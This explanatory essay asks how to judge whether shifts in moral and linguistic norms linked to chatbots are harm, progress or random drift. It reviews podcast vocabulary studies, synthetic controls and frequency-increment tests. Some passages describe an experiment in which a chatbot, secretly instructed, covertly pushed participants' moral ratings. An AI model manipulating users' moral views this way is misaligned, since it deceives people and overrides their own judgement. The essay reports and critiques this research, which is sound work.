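# How to tell harmful AI-driven norm change from moral progress or neutral drift

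## Norms, norm change and the three possible verdicts

Norms are the standards a group shares about what its members may, must and must not do. Some concern morality, such as the standard that a manager should not hand jobs to relatives, and others concern language, such as the standard that a letter to a stranger opens with a greeting. Norms have always changed, and new technologies have often contributed. A recent example is large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which people use to draft messages, get advice and discuss right and wrong. When a norm shifts after people take up such a tool, some observers see harm, some see moral progress, and others see only drift, meaning change in custom with no direction.

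An experiment in Hong Kong suggests how a shift might start. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults to rate the immorality of various acts on a nine-point scale. In one scenario, a manager promotes a relative despite her poor performance. Each participant then discussed four scenarios with a chatbot secretly instructed to argue for leniency if the participant's rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below. A second chatbot discussed four other scenarios without addressing morality.

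Among the 47 people who came back two weeks later, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 straight after the chatbot argued for leniency, and was 6.81 at the two-week follow-up. Where it argued for strictness, which it did with 26 of them, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67. Ratings of the control scenarios showed no significant change. The chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to move anyway when people answer a second time. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this tendency as the explanation.

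A few dozen people changing their ratings is not yet a change in a norm. But suppose the lenient half of the experiment were repeated on a larger scale. In a country where most office workers consult chatbots, average condemnation of the manager falls by half a point over several years. Three people could accept that fact and still disagree about what it means. One calls it a harm, because applicants without relatives in the firm have lost some protection. Another calls it progress, because the old standard wrongly treated ordinary family loyalty as corruption. The third calls it drift, because people happened to copy a milder attitude and may return to the old one in ten years.

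### What a norm is

Here, a norm is a shared standard, moral or linguistic, that people follow partly because they expect others to follow it and to object when someone breaks it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* similarly describes norms as a group's rules, maintained by social sanctions, about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden.

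The expectations separate a norm from a habit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives the example of brushing teeth in the morning, which most people do and would do whatever their neighbours did. A norm can also exist where hardly anyone visibly follows it. The same entry recounts a report that starving hunters among the Ik people went out alone to avoid having to share their prey. An observer would have seen very little sharing, even though the norm of sharing was the reason they hunted alone.

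Philosophers disagree about which mental states a norm requires. Cristina Bicchieri holds that people conform to a norm because they believe that enough others conform and that enough others expect them to. Geoffrey Brennan and his co-authors hold that a significant proportion of the group must themselves have attitudes that support the principle, and that a significant proportion must know this. The two accounts can disagree about cases of pluralistic ignorance, where people privately reject a standard and wrongly think that everyone else accepts it. Van de Poel (2022), in *Understanding value change*, takes from Bicchieri the example of female genital cutting in Sudan, Djibouti and Burkina Faso, where surveys find the practice widespread and personal support for it low. Bicchieri's account can still count the practice as a norm if support falls too low for it to qualify on the Brennan account.

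Bicchieri's version seems more useful for thinking about chatbots. A chatbot that tells users "most people are fine with this" could weaken a norm by changing what they think others will put up with, even if no one's own opinion of the act changes.

What people do, what they approve of and how they word it can therefore each change alone. In a well-known 1934 study, the sociologist Richard LaPiere found widespread anti-Chinese attitudes in the United States alongside tolerant behaviour towards the Chinese people he observed. Approval itself has parts that can change separately. Teng and colleagues also asked how severely each wrongdoer should be punished, and those answers moved little and inconsistently. After the chatbot argued for leniency, participants thought the acts less wrong but showed no significant change in how much punishment they wanted. Wording is even less closely tied to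 approval. Someone who picks up "I hear your concern" from a chatbot may care about the concern exactly as much as before, so measurements of AI's effect on speech do not by themselves show that morals have changed.

### Written rules and unwritten ones

How a norm changes depends a good deal on whether people can state it. Leibo and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, call a norm explicit when the relevant community shares a standard wording for it, as with laws and proverbs. Implicit norms have no such wording. People know roughly how close to stand to a friend in conversation, or how much to tip, but they give different answers when asked for the rule. The two kinds can conflict. On a road with a posted limit of 65 miles per hour, everyone may expect everyone else to drive at 75 and honk at a driver who obeys the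 sign.

Legal systems include rules for making and amending laws, so legislators can change a law deliberately. Proverbs are also explicit norms, but they have no such procedure and rarely change. Implicit norms change as people watch what others do and what others object to. Each objection gives onlookers some evidence that the act is objectionable, so more of them object, and the change can accelerate. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets et al., 2025) cites smoking in public places, which informal disapproval had largely ended before comprehensive bans arrived. Laws can also change attitudes. American states legalised same-sex marriage at different times, and researchers who compared them concluded that legalisation itself changed people's views.

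Chatbots probably have most of their effect on implicit norms. When a chatbot tells a user that an email sounds rude, it adds a little to the disapproval the user has seen, much as a colleague's wince would. Leibo and colleagues hold that an individual can change a norm only by influencing a large or powerful enough group. A popular chatbot doesn't fit this account neatly, because it is a single source that reaches such a group every day.

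### How technology changes morality

Danaher and Sætra (2023), in *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*, sort the ways technology changes morality into six mechanisms across three domains: how people make morally loaded decisions, how they relate to each other and how they perceive situations. They use "morality" to mean social morality, which is what people believe and do about right and wrong. They leave open whether what really is right or wrong has changed. They do not claim that the list is complete, or that technology is ever the decisive cause.

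| Domain | What technology changes | An example from Danaher and Sætra |
|---|---|---|
| Decisional | The options people have | Mechanical ventilators can keep a body alive after the brain has stopped working, which raised the question of taking organs for donation |
| Decisional | The costs of an option | Contraception cut the yearly risk of unwanted pregnancy from upwards of 85% to under 5%, and the taboo on sex outside marriage weakened |
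| Relational | Who can have a relationship with whom | Digital communication connects distant strangers, and robots may become partners themselves |
| Relational | Burdens and expectations | Email and mobile phones created an expectation of quick replies |
| Relational | The balance of power | Car salespeople became more honest once buyers could compare prices online |
| Perceptual | Information, mental models and metaphors | Ultrasound images led parents to see the foetus as a possible patient |

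Language models plausibly affect all three domains. In the decisional domain, they make considerate messages easier to produce. Someone who would have put off a letter of condolence for weeks can now have one in seconds. That could erode the standard that people write such letters themselves, or it could create a stricter standard under which they no longer have any excuse for not writing. Danaher and Sætra describe the same ambiguity in the history of the washing machine. On one account it freed women for paid work, and on another it raised expectations about clean clothes and kept women doing laundry.

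In the relational domain, Leibo and colleagues imagine a family that talks for decades with a "generative ghost", an AI that has learned from a dead grandmother's diaries, messages and videos. It retells her stories and helps settle quarrels, and her great-grandchildren may come to think they owe it care. Danaher and Sætra themselves disagree about whether such relationships are good. Danaher has argued that relationships with machines can have the same kind of value as those between humans, while Sætra thinks that love for a robot would be a deficient kind of love, based on convenience and control.

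Perception is harder to define precisely. A chatbot that presents every dilemma as a list of costs and benefits may teach its users to notice consequences before promises. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) describes research on a closely related possibility, that language models can shift people's inclinations between rule-based and consequence-based morality.

In *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change*, a reply to Danaher and Sætra, Hopster, Rueda and Hillenbrink (2025) argue that this scheme leaves out concepts. The ventilator created a new physical state, a body with a beating heart and no brain function. Doctors and lawyers did not know what they were allowed to do with a patient in that state until the concept of "brain death" gained currency after a Harvard committee's 1968 report. The concept made it permissible to disconnect the ventilator and retrieve organs.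 Hopster and colleagues therefore treat concepts as a second stage, through which changes in decisions, relationships and perceptions affect morality. Concepts can also prevent moral change. People who continue to apply "moral agent" only to humans have a reason to deny that status even to a machine that talks well.

They distinguish three versions of the claim that concepts shape moral change. In the weakest version, concepts often do. In the moderate version, which they find plausible, concepts always do. For example, the expectation of quick replies becomes a moral change only once people start to speak of something like a duty to respond. The strongest version adds that the concepts themselves must change. The weak version seems to be enough here, because if people expect prompt replies and complain when none comes, a norm exists whether or not anyone calls it a duty. Even the weak version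 is a reason to take vocabulary seriously. A new synonym for "important" is probably harmless, but a new habit of calling things "abuse" or "consent" changes which acts people condemn.

### Harm, progress and drift

Drift is change that comes from chance in who copies whom, with no force favouring one variant over another. Calling a shift drift is therefore a claim about its causes. The competing claim is selection, in which some force consistently favours one variant. Harm and progress are evaluations. A harm sets back someone's interests, and moral progress is a change for the better by some stated standard.

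Van de Poel separates explaining a change in norms from judging it, and his main example is the contraceptive pill in the Netherlands. Condoms had existed for centuries, so the mere possibility of sex without pregnancy cannot explain why sexual morals changed when they did. Part of the explanation is that family doctors, who had been reluctant to prescribe unreliable contraceptives that might lead to abortions, found the pill acceptable. Women could also take it for medical reasons, which made it less of a taboo, and by 1976 some 40% of Dutch women used it. Private attitudes had already begun to loosen before the pill arrived. Someone who accepts this whole explanation can still welcome the new morality, deplore it or think it morally irrelevant. The causes have some bearing on the judgement, since people may have had good or bad reasons for changing their minds, but van de Poel does not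 think they settle it.

A shift can be both drift and harmful, as it would be if the pupils of a school settled on a cruel nickname for children who stammer just by copying one another at random. A shift can also come from AI and be good, for example if chatbots persuaded many parents to stop hitting their children. Even progress can harm some people, as the end of nepotism harms relatives who would have been given jobs.

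The word "neutral" causes much of the confusion, because it has a causal sense and an evaluative one. A change is neutral in the causal sense when nothing favoured its direction, and neutral in the evaluative sense when its result is neither better nor worse. The nickname is neutral only in the causal sense. Leibo and colleagues similarly warn that a norm can be arbitrary, in that people could have settled on another, and still matter to those who live under it. A change can also be neutral only in the evaluative sense. If a language model consistently uses one of two equally good synonyms more than the other and its users follow, the change is due to selection, even if the developer never intended it, but it leaves nobody worse off.

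Judging a change to be neutral in the evaluative sense also differs from not knowing whether it is good or bad. Van de Poel lists moral uncertainty as a separate verdict from progress, regress and neutrality, because a new technology can put people in situations that nobody has enough experience to judge. Uncertainty is probably the right verdict for now on many shifts involving chatbots.

### Compared with what?

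Anyone who calls a shift better or worse is comparing the actual outcome with some other state of affairs, the baseline, and people often leave it unstated. The obvious baseline is the past. Another is a counterfactual, what would have happened had some stated thing been different, for instance had a company never released its chatbot. The choice can alter the size of an effect or even reverse it. In the Hong Kong experiment, ratings in the leniency condition fell by 0.67 points over two weeks. Ratings of the control scenarios slipped by 0.20 over the same period, a change small enough to be chance. Measured against the past, then, the persuasive chatbot moved people by 0.67 points, and measured against the control scenarios by about 0.47. (The comparison is rough, because the control scenarios started from milder ratings.)

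The gap can be far larger with real norms. If condemnation of the nepotistic manager fell by half a point, but would have fallen by a full point without chatbots, then chatbots slowed the change they appear to have caused. Someone who thinks people are owed fair treatment at work may reject both baselines and ask instead how far the new norm falls short of that treatment.

It makes sense to ask first whether AI caused the shift, since otherwise it deserves neither blame nor credit, and whether chance copying could have produced the same pattern. The next step is to set a baseline, because "better" and "worse" mean little without one. One can then judge the new norm and, separately, how people came to hold it, since a chatbot with hidden instructions might lead them to a good norm by bad means. Even a better norm may be worrying if everyone now holds it or if nobody will be able to correct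 it later. The last question is who, if anyone, lost by the change.

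## Establishing that AI caused the shift

The easiest way to look for an effect of AI is to compare what people did before and after chatbots arrived. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, made this comparison with 17 podcasts, mostly about science and technology. They counted 20 words that chatbots overuse, such as "delve" and "intricate", in about 11 million words of conversation from before 2022 and another 11 million from after it. On a weighted average, the words became about 23% more common. They also counted 87 synonyms, such as "explore" for "delve", to check whether the speakers' vocabulary had changed generally. The synonyms rose by about 3%, which could easily be chance.

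This doesn't show that AI caused the rise, and Anderson and colleagues leave the cause open. Some of the words may already have been becoming more common before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and comparing averages from before and after that date doesn't show when a rise began. Changes in topic could also matter. The verb "align" had one of the clearest increases, perhaps partly because technology podcasts now often discuss aligning AI with human values. The synonyms are also a doubtful baseline, because a speaker who picks up "delve" may say "explore" less often. The difference between the two words would then exaggerate AI's effect.

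What the comparison lacks is an estimate of how often people would have said "delve" if ChatGPT had never come out.

### How a synthetic control works

In 2010 Alberto Abadie, Alexis Diamond and Jens Hainmueller published an estimate of how California's tobacco control programme had affected smoking. No single state was similar enough to California to serve as a comparison, so they combined several, weighting them so that their combined smoking figures followed California's in the years before the programme. The later figures for this combination, called a synthetic control, showed roughly what would have happened in California without the programme. The estimated effect is the gap between those figures and California's actual figures.

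Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, applied the method to words. Their July 2026 version follows podcasts up to April 2026. In place of California they have a "treated" word, one that ChatGPT favours. In place of the other states they have "donor" words, which ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids. For each word they recorded the share of podcast episodes containing it, month by month. A computer then found the weights, none of them negative and all adding up to 1, with which the donors best reproduced the treated word's path over the six years before the release. If y is the treated word's frequency in a given month, x₁, x₂ and so on are the donors' frequencies in that month, and w₁, w₂ and so on are the weights, then

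estimated effect = y − (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …)

The weights stay the same after the release. For "delve", the donor words with the most weight are "arc" (24%), "dose" (20%), "convey" (16%), "trauma" (12%) and "Mars" (11%). The team excluded the 20 words closest in meaning to each treated word because the treated word might displace them, so these donors have little to do with delving. Frequencies are on a logarithmic scale, so a gap translates into a percentage.

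The gap measures ChatGPT's effect only if three assumptions hold. Speakers must not have changed their habits in anticipation of the release. The mixture must have tracked the treated word closely for long enough before the release that the match is unlikely to be luck. And ChatGPT must not have changed how often people use the donor words. This last assumption is the hardest to defend, since a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users might shift the whole vocabulary a little. Yakura and colleagues admit that they can't rule this out, but point out that the gap would still show that words ChatGPT overuses became more common relative to neutral words, which it neither overuses nor underuses. They seem right, but this means the percentages are safer as comparisons with neutral words than with a world without ChatGPT.

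### The rise and fall of "delve"

To find out which words ChatGPT favours, the team asked OpenAI's models to polish thousands of human-written texts, then compared how many originals and how many edited versions contained each word. "Delve" ranked highest. In one set of scientific abstracts, editing by GPT-3.5, the model behind the early ChatGPT, multiplied the odds that an abstract contained the word by about 380.

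The researchers chose podcasts because speakers in unscripted conversation produce the words themselves, while written text may be copied directly from a chatbot. They began with 1.4 million episodes and kept those in which at least two people took turns speaking. Three assistants rated 399 episodes for spontaneity by listening for filler words, repetitions and hesitations. The team trained a classifier on these ratings, and it was about 90% accurate on episodes held back for testing. Filtering left 824,634 episodes, or 737,083 hours of conversation. The classifier analyzed only twelve and a half minutes from the middle of each episode, so the remaining episodes could still contain AI-written introductions or advertisements. The team also used a language model to exclude irrelevant uses of a word, such as "Swift" in Taylor Swift's name.

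The table gives the gap between "delve" and its synthetic control at two periods after the release.

| Podcasts | 13 to 18 months after release | November 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sports | −7% | −38% |
| Sample across all categories | +9% | −35% |

The rise in science and technology podcasts is well outside what chance would produce, with a 95% confidence interval from 22% to 63%. The rise in business podcasts is just significant, and the rise in education podcasts falls just short of significance. In the sample across all categories, the interval runs from −15% to +32%, so there is little evidence that English-speaking podcasters in general took up the word.

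Use of "delve" peaked around the middle of 2024. By the end of the period it was below its synthetic control in every sample, though only the drop in the all-category sample is close to statistically significant. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers began avoiding the word after the media made it famous as a sign of AI. OpenAI's models also changed, and GPT-5 uses "delve" less than human writers do. A norm shift has to last, and the rise in "delve" had disappeared in about three years. Use of other words, including "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", remained elevated.

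To check that "delve" had not risen by luck, the team repeated the analysis for each of 100 donor words, as if ChatGPT had favoured that word. After the release, none departed from its own synthetic control as sharply, relative to its earlier fit, as "delve" did. This is called a placebo test, because there should be no effect where there was no treatment. In a second placebo test, the team pretended that ChatGPT had come out in each of 28 earlier months and looked at the 36 words in the top 1% of ChatGPT's preferences. On average, growth in the use of these words sped up at the real release date but not at any of the false ones. This also counts against the idea that ChatGPT was only repeating words already on the rise.

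After the release, 28 of those 36 words rose relative to their synthetic controls, 13 of them clearly, and two clearly fell. The average gain shrinks as words that ChatGPT favours less are included, as expected if ChatGPT were the source. Words that ChatGPT avoids did not become rarer, perhaps because people notice a word's repeated use more than its absence. Results for single words are less reliable. Yakura and colleagues find that "crucial" rose relative to its synthetic control, while Anderson and colleagues find that it fell by a quarter in their smaller set of podcasts.

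The podcasts can't show how the words got into people's speech, so the team ran a preregistered experiment with 496 people. Each played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that always used one word from each of nine pairs, such as "mug" rather than "cup". The team chose the words at random. After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used a given word 58% of the time if the chatbot had used it and 23% of the time if the chatbot had used its synonym. Only 15 people noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

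Random assignment rules out fashion as an explanation, though three minutes is a short time and people have little reason to resist a word like "mug". The effect was about as large as those earlier researchers found in conversations between people. People may therefore pick up words from a machine much as they do from each other, except that one machine can talk with millions of people at once.

### Excess vocabulary in scientific papers

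Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, used a simpler baseline, with an idea borrowed from studies that estimated Covid deaths by comparing total deaths with the number expected from earlier years. They took 15.1 million biomedical abstracts and projected each word's frequency in 2024 from its own frequency in 2021 and 2022:

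expected 2024 = 2022 level + 2 × (rise from 2021 to 2022, or zero if it fell)

A word found in 10% of abstracts in 2021 and 11% in 2022 would be expected in 13% of abstracts in 2024, and anything above that is excess. The rule never projects a decline, so the estimates of excess are conservative.

"Delves" turned up 28 times as often as expected. By combining many such words, the team estimated that at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts had been processed with a language model. Four words that mark papers about Covid peaked at an excess of only 6.9% in 2021. The excess words during the pandemic were also nearly all related to its subject matter, such as "respiratory", whereas those in 2024 were nearly all stylistic.

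Extrapolation is easy to do and check, but it uses only a word's own past. If something other than AI had changed scientific style in 2023, the projection would not account for it, and researchers would wrongly attribute the change to AI. A synthetic control offers some protection because it also uses the donor words' frequencies in 2023, which would reflect a change that affected words generally. Kobak and colleagues partly address this weakness of extrapolation by applying their method to earlier years. From 2013 to 2019, no word exceeded its projection by more than one percentage point.

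The bigger difference between the two methods is what they attribute to AI. A scientist whose abstract is full of "delves" may have pasted in a chatbot's draft without even liking the word. Kobak and colleagues say their method can't distinguish this from scientists picking up the words in their own writing, which they guess is a much smaller and slower effect.

Projections also become less reliable with time. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) updated the work using nearly 1.2 million full papers and a straight line fitted to data from 2018 to 2022. In December 2025, the word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, against a projected 33%. Even if every abstract written with AI contained "these" as a result, at least a quarter of abstracts must have been written with AI, because (0.50 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) is about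 0.25. Using many marker words and full papers raises the estimate to 89%.

That figure depends on knowing how people would write without AI, three years after it became common. The method counts some human prose as AI-assisted if scientists have begun to copy chatbots in their own writing, and misses some AI-assisted prose if they have begun to avoid "delve". Holzwarth and colleagues don't know which effect is larger, but they expect both to be small compared with the effect of direct editing by AI. Surveys of researchers are broadly consistent with their estimates. In one from mid-2025, over 70% said they used language models for help with writing.

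If most papers are now written with some help from AI, the style of scientific writing can change without any scientist's taste changing. The new style might still become a norm if reviewers come to expect it and object when it is missing, but word counts can't show whether they do.

### From words to moral judgements

For moral judgement, the best evidence of causation comes from experiments, where researchers decide who talks to the chatbot about what. In the Hong Kong experiment, Teng and colleagues had participants rate a scenario before and after each five-minute conversation. The control conversations were about topics such as whether cats are better than dogs. Ratings in the control condition averaged 5.58 before the chat, 5.55 after it and 5.38 two weeks later, while ratings of the scenarios that the chatbot argued about moved in the direction it argued for.

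The experiment shows what a chatbot can do when told to persuade people covertly, which may differ from what it does when somebody asks for help with an email. It also had no human persuader for comparison, and the same arguments from a person might have worked just as well. Teng and colleagues suggest that AI's influence may outlast that of other people, citing earlier work in which conformity to others' opinions faded within about three days. But going along with a group is quite different from hearing five minutes of argument.

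Regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme ratings to move back towards the middle, would also look exactly like successful persuasion here. Someone in an unusually severe mood may give the nepotistic manager an 8 and, when asked again, a 7. The steady average in the control condition doesn't rule this out. That average started near the middle of the scale because it combined high and low ratings, and their drifts towards the middle would largely cancel out. The overall "persuasion index" has the same weakness, because it counts movement towards the middle from either side as success in the moral conversations, but lets falls offset rises in the control condition.

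Teng and colleagues therefore split the control ratings into those that began above 5 and those below. Over the five minutes of a conversation, neither group changed significantly, but the ratings the chatbot argued about did. The difference was clear for low ratings (p = 0.008) and only just significant for high ones (p = 0.045), so the immediate effect is probably real.

The two-week effect is less secure. Between the end of the conversation and the follow-up, the high control ratings fell significantly, as regression to the mean predicts, while the ratings that the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. The researchers take this as a sign that persuasion lasted. But the control ratings were moving closer to the persuaded ones, so some of the fall seen after two weeks might have happened without any persuasion. For low ratings, the persuaded and control groups did not differ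 significantly in how they changed over the two weeks. The checks don't compare the first rating with the follow-up within these split groups, which would be the most useful comparison.

Greco, La Cava and colleagues (2025) studied what chatbots do to moral language when nobody has told them to persuade. In *Exploring LLMs' Ability to Spontaneously and Conditionally Modify Moral Expressions*, they gave 12 openly available models 20,980 tweets, Reddit posts and news passages to revise, rewrite or continue. A classifier scored each text before and after on five themes from a psychological theory of morality: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity.

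Revising and rewriting left the overall strength of moral language almost unchanged, with an average shift between −0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from −1.5 to 1.5. The order of the five moral themes changed more. Rewriting reversed an average of 1 to 2.5 of the ten possible pairs, depending on the model, so a text mainly about fairness might end up with more weight on loyalty. Continuing a text shifted the strength of moral language much more, by 0.22 to 0.45 on average. The models even added moral themes, mostly authority and loyalty, to texts that human readers had labelled as having no moral content.

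The reordering is weaker evidence than it may appear, because two themes that are barely present in a text can swap ranks after a tiny change in score, and there were no human editors for comparison. The models were also small by current standards, although a preliminary test with the larger GPT-4o gave similar results. The finding about continuation seems more reliable, and it matters for anyone who lets a chatbot finish a post about a political dispute.

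None of these studies measures a change in a population's moral norms. Yakura and colleagues studied a population's vocabulary, Teng and colleagues studied the moral judgements of a few dozen people, and Greco and colleagues studied texts. Researchers could perhaps adapt the method used on podcasts by finding moral questions on which popular chatbots lean consistently one way, matching them with questions on which chatbots have no particular lean, and checking whether the public's answers to the two sets diverged after 2022. Matching would be harder, though, because the podcasts supplied six years of monthly figures, while a survey that repeats its moral questions every year or two would supply only a handful.

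### How attribution goes wrong

Other events also changed which words people used around the time of ChatGPT's release. When Yakura and colleagues searched for the words whose use changed most clearly after that date, whether or not ChatGPT favours them, the four steepest falls were in "pandemic", "vaccine", "corona" and "virus". The rises included "gpu" and "python", because of the boom in machine learning. These words had synthetic controls too, but no mixture of ordinary words could have predicted the end of the pandemic news. The stronger evidence for ChatGPT's influence is that the words it favours rose, and the ones it favours most rose most. A claim about morals needs a similar link. If people became more lenient towards the nepotistic manager after 2022, evidence that chatbots are lenient about nepotism would strengthen the case that they caused the change.

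AI-written text can also pass for human text. Anderson and colleagues call this "human-authorship indeterminacy", which is why they turned to unscripted speech. Models tend to add moral language when they continue a text, so a rise in AI-assisted posting could make the public seem more moralistic to someone studying online posts, even if nobody's opinions had changed. Survey answers could mislead in the same way when respondents let a chatbot write them.

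A change in moral vocabulary is weak evidence of a change in values, since a manager can learn to talk about "fairness" from a chatbot and keep promoting his relatives. To show that the norm against nepotism had weakened, a researcher would have to find that colleagues object less to such promotions, or that they no longer expect anyone else to object.

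## Testing whether the shift is more than drift

Norms can change a lot by chance. If people copy whoever they happen to notice, some customs will spread and others will disappear. Yakura and colleagues accounted for this by checking how far 100 ordinary words strayed from their synthetic controls. A moral norm rarely has 100 comparable cases, so the alternative is to compare its shift with a model of what chance alone would produce. The best-known models and tests come from genetics, and researchers have applied them mostly to language.

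### Change by random copying

Bentley, Hahn and Shennan (2004), in *Random drift and culture change*, simulated a population in which each person has one variant of a custom, such as a first name or a pottery motif. At every step, a new set of people replaces the old one. Most newcomers copy someone picked at random from the previous step, but a small fraction invent a new variant. Biologists call this the neutral model because nobody prefers any variant.

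The simulations produced a few very popular variants and many rare ones. The researchers found the same pattern in American first names, in patent citations and on pots from German farming settlements of around 5000 BC, and concluded that cultural choices are often value-neutral.

That conclusion hasn't held up well. *You Name It* (Kessler, Maruvka and colleagues, 2012) found that deterministic forces drive almost all of the rise and fall of baby names, even though the distribution of popularity across names looks like what drift would produce. Kandler and Shennan (2013) found that neutral copying did not adequately describe how pottery decoration changed in early Neolithic Central Europe, and one of them had co-written the original paper. Very different processes can produce the same mix of common and rare variants, so a test for drift has to follow variants over time.

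Bentley and colleagues also proposed using the model more modestly, as a null hypothesis to rule out before looking for other explanations. Later researchers have mostly used it this way.

### How far chance can carry a norm

Suppose a share x of people follow a norm, and each of N people in the next round copies someone at random. On average the share stays at x, but in any one round it will land a little above or below, with

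variance of the next share = x(1 − x) / N

If 20% follow the norm and N is 100, the variance is 0.2 × 0.8 / 100 = 0.0016, and the standard deviation is its square root, 4 percentage points. If N is 10,000, the standard deviation is 0.4 points.

These movements accumulate because each round starts where the last one ended and nothing pulls the share back. After t rounds the variance is x(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − 1/N)^t). With an N of 100 and a starting share of 20%, the standard deviation after 25 rounds is about 19 points, so the norm could well have reached 40% or vanished.

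A rise from 20% to 40% can look as if it had a specific cause even when it is drift, partly because people study the norms that changed. In the neutral model, variants that appeared at about the same time keep the same average share as they age, but their individual shares spread out, and a few become very popular. A researcher who picks out those few will find large rises every time.

Averaging can make drift look even more like directed change. In *Detecting evolutionary forces in language change*, Newberry, Ahern and colleagues (2017) simulated a jagged series from pure drift, then averaged it within five periods. This produced a smooth S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again. Linguists have often taken this shape as evidence of a force favouring the new form.

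*Reliable Detection and Quantification of Selective Forces in Language Change* (Guerrero Montero, Karjus and colleagues, 2023) explains that effective N depends on the number of people, who is connected to whom, how often people use the variants and how long they remember what they heard. A country of millions could therefore have a small effective N for a custom that people rarely encounter.

### The frequency increment test

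A large change in a variant's share could mean that something favoured it, or that the population size, N, is small and drift is strong. *Identifying Signatures of Selection in Genetic Time Series* (Feder, Kryazhimskiy and Plotkin, 2013) introduces the frequency increment test for cases where N is unknown. The test estimates the strength of drift from how unevenly the variant's share changes over time.

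The first step is to take each change in share and divide it by its expected spread under drift, leaving out the unknown N:

Y = (new share − old share) / √(2 × old share × (1 − old share) × time between them)

The division is needed because drift moves a share more when it is near 50% than when it is near 0% or 100%, and more over ten years than over one. After rescaling, if only drift is at work, the Ys should have about the same spread and average zero. The second step is a t-test of whether their average differs from zero by more than chance would explain.

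At a hypothetical company, staff close their emails with either "Best" or "Regards". Over six years, the share choosing "Best" rises from 20% to 50%.

| Year | Share | Change | Expected spread, without N | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | | | |
| 2 | 0.24 | +0.04 | 0.566 | 0.071 |
| 3 | 0.33 | +0.09 | 0.604 | 0.149 |
| 4 | 0.36 | +0.03 | 0.665 | 0.045 |
| 5 | 0.45 | +0.09 | 0.679 | 0.133 |
| 6 | 0.50 | +0.05 | 0.704 | 0.071 |

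For year 2, the expected spread is √(2 × 0.20 × 0.80) = 0.566, so Y = 0.04 / 0.566 = 0.071. The five Ys average 0.094, with a standard deviation of 0.045. The standard error is 0.045 / √5 = 0.020, so t = 0.094 / 0.020, or about 4.7. With five changes, drift would produce a t at least this far from zero only about 0.9% of the time, so the test rejects drift at the usual 5% level.

At a second company the share also rises from 20% to 50%, but it passes through 35%, 28%, 45% and 38% on the way. The average Y is slightly higher, at 0.101, but the standard deviation is 0.189, so t is only 1.2. Drift would produce a value that extreme about 30% of the time. The large swings suggest a small N, and with a small N chance could easily move a share from 20% to 50%. A rise counts against drift if it is steady relative to its fluctuations, however large or small it is overall.

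### What the test found in English

Newberry and colleagues applied the test to 36 English verbs with two past-tense forms, such as "sneaked" and "snuck", using American texts from 1810 to 2009. It rejected drift for six verbs. The irregular form was gaining in four ("lit", "woke", "snuck" and "dove") and the regular form in two ("weaved" and "smelled"). Testing 36 verbs at the 5% level should produce about two false alarms, so the team estimated the false-discovery rate among the six at 30%.

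Drift alone could explain the change in most of the verbs, including the shifts from "spilt" to "spilled" and from "burnt" to "burned", which earlier researchers had described as regularization. Drift was also stronger for rarer verbs. If the same is true of moral norms, standards that people rarely apply, such as how to behave at a funeral, should drift more than everyday ones.

The team also studied the spread of "do" as a helping verb. English speakers once said "You say not" and "Say you?" but came to prefer "You do not say" and "Do you say?" The test rejected drift for the negative statements (p = 0.005) but not for the affirmative questions (p = 0.18). Newberry and colleagues suggest that "do" first became common in questions by chance, and that speakers then favoured it elsewhere for consistency or ease. If they are right, one shift can involve both drift and selection, and the test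 result may depend on which stage a researcher examines.

### Bins and better tests

Few verbs occur often enough for reliable yearly shares, so Newberry and colleagues pooled years into bins, between 6 and 13 per verb. For "light", the first bin covered 1810 to 1863 and the last covered 1994 to 2009. *Challenges in detecting evolutionary forces in language change using diachronic corpora* (Karjus, Kirby and colleagues, 2018) repeated the analysis with 13 ways of dividing the years. In most of them, between three and seven verbs showed selection, much as in the original study, but they weren't always the same verbs. "Sneak" passed the 5% threshold in almost all the divisions with variable-length bins and in none with fixed-length bins.

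The t-test also assumes that the Ys roughly follow a bell curve, and only 63% of the results passed a check for this. S-shaped rises, which the test is meant to detect, tend to fail the check. In simulations, binning raised the rate of false alarms under pure drift. When selection was very strong, the test often missed it, because the whole change could take place within a bin or two.

Karjus and colleagues point out a further weakness that matters for AI. If people first favour a variant and later turn against it, the rise and fall cancel out, and the test indicates drift. Use of "delve" has recently risen and fallen in this way, so someone who tested the whole period might conclude that its frequency had changed only by chance.

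In *Classifying evolutionary forces in language change using neural networks*, Karsdorp, Manjavacas and colleagues (2020) addressed the binning problem by training a neural network on simulated histories, half with selection and half without, each divided into a random number of bins. The network classified 24 of the 36 verbs the same way under every division they tried, and it attributed more verbs to selection than the original test had. Guerrero Montero and colleagues object that all the simulated histories used an N of 1,000, whereas estimates of N for these verbs range from about 80 to 22,500. The network's score is also hard to interpret because it is not the probability that drift explains the data.

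Their own method estimates N and the strength of selection together. It replaces the bell curve, which allows impossible shares below 0% or above 100%, with a distribution that gives separate probabilities to a variant dying out and to it taking over completely. To get a p-value, they fit each verb's history with and without selection. They then simulate 1,000 histories under drift alone and count how often allowing for selection improves the fit as much as it did for the real verb.

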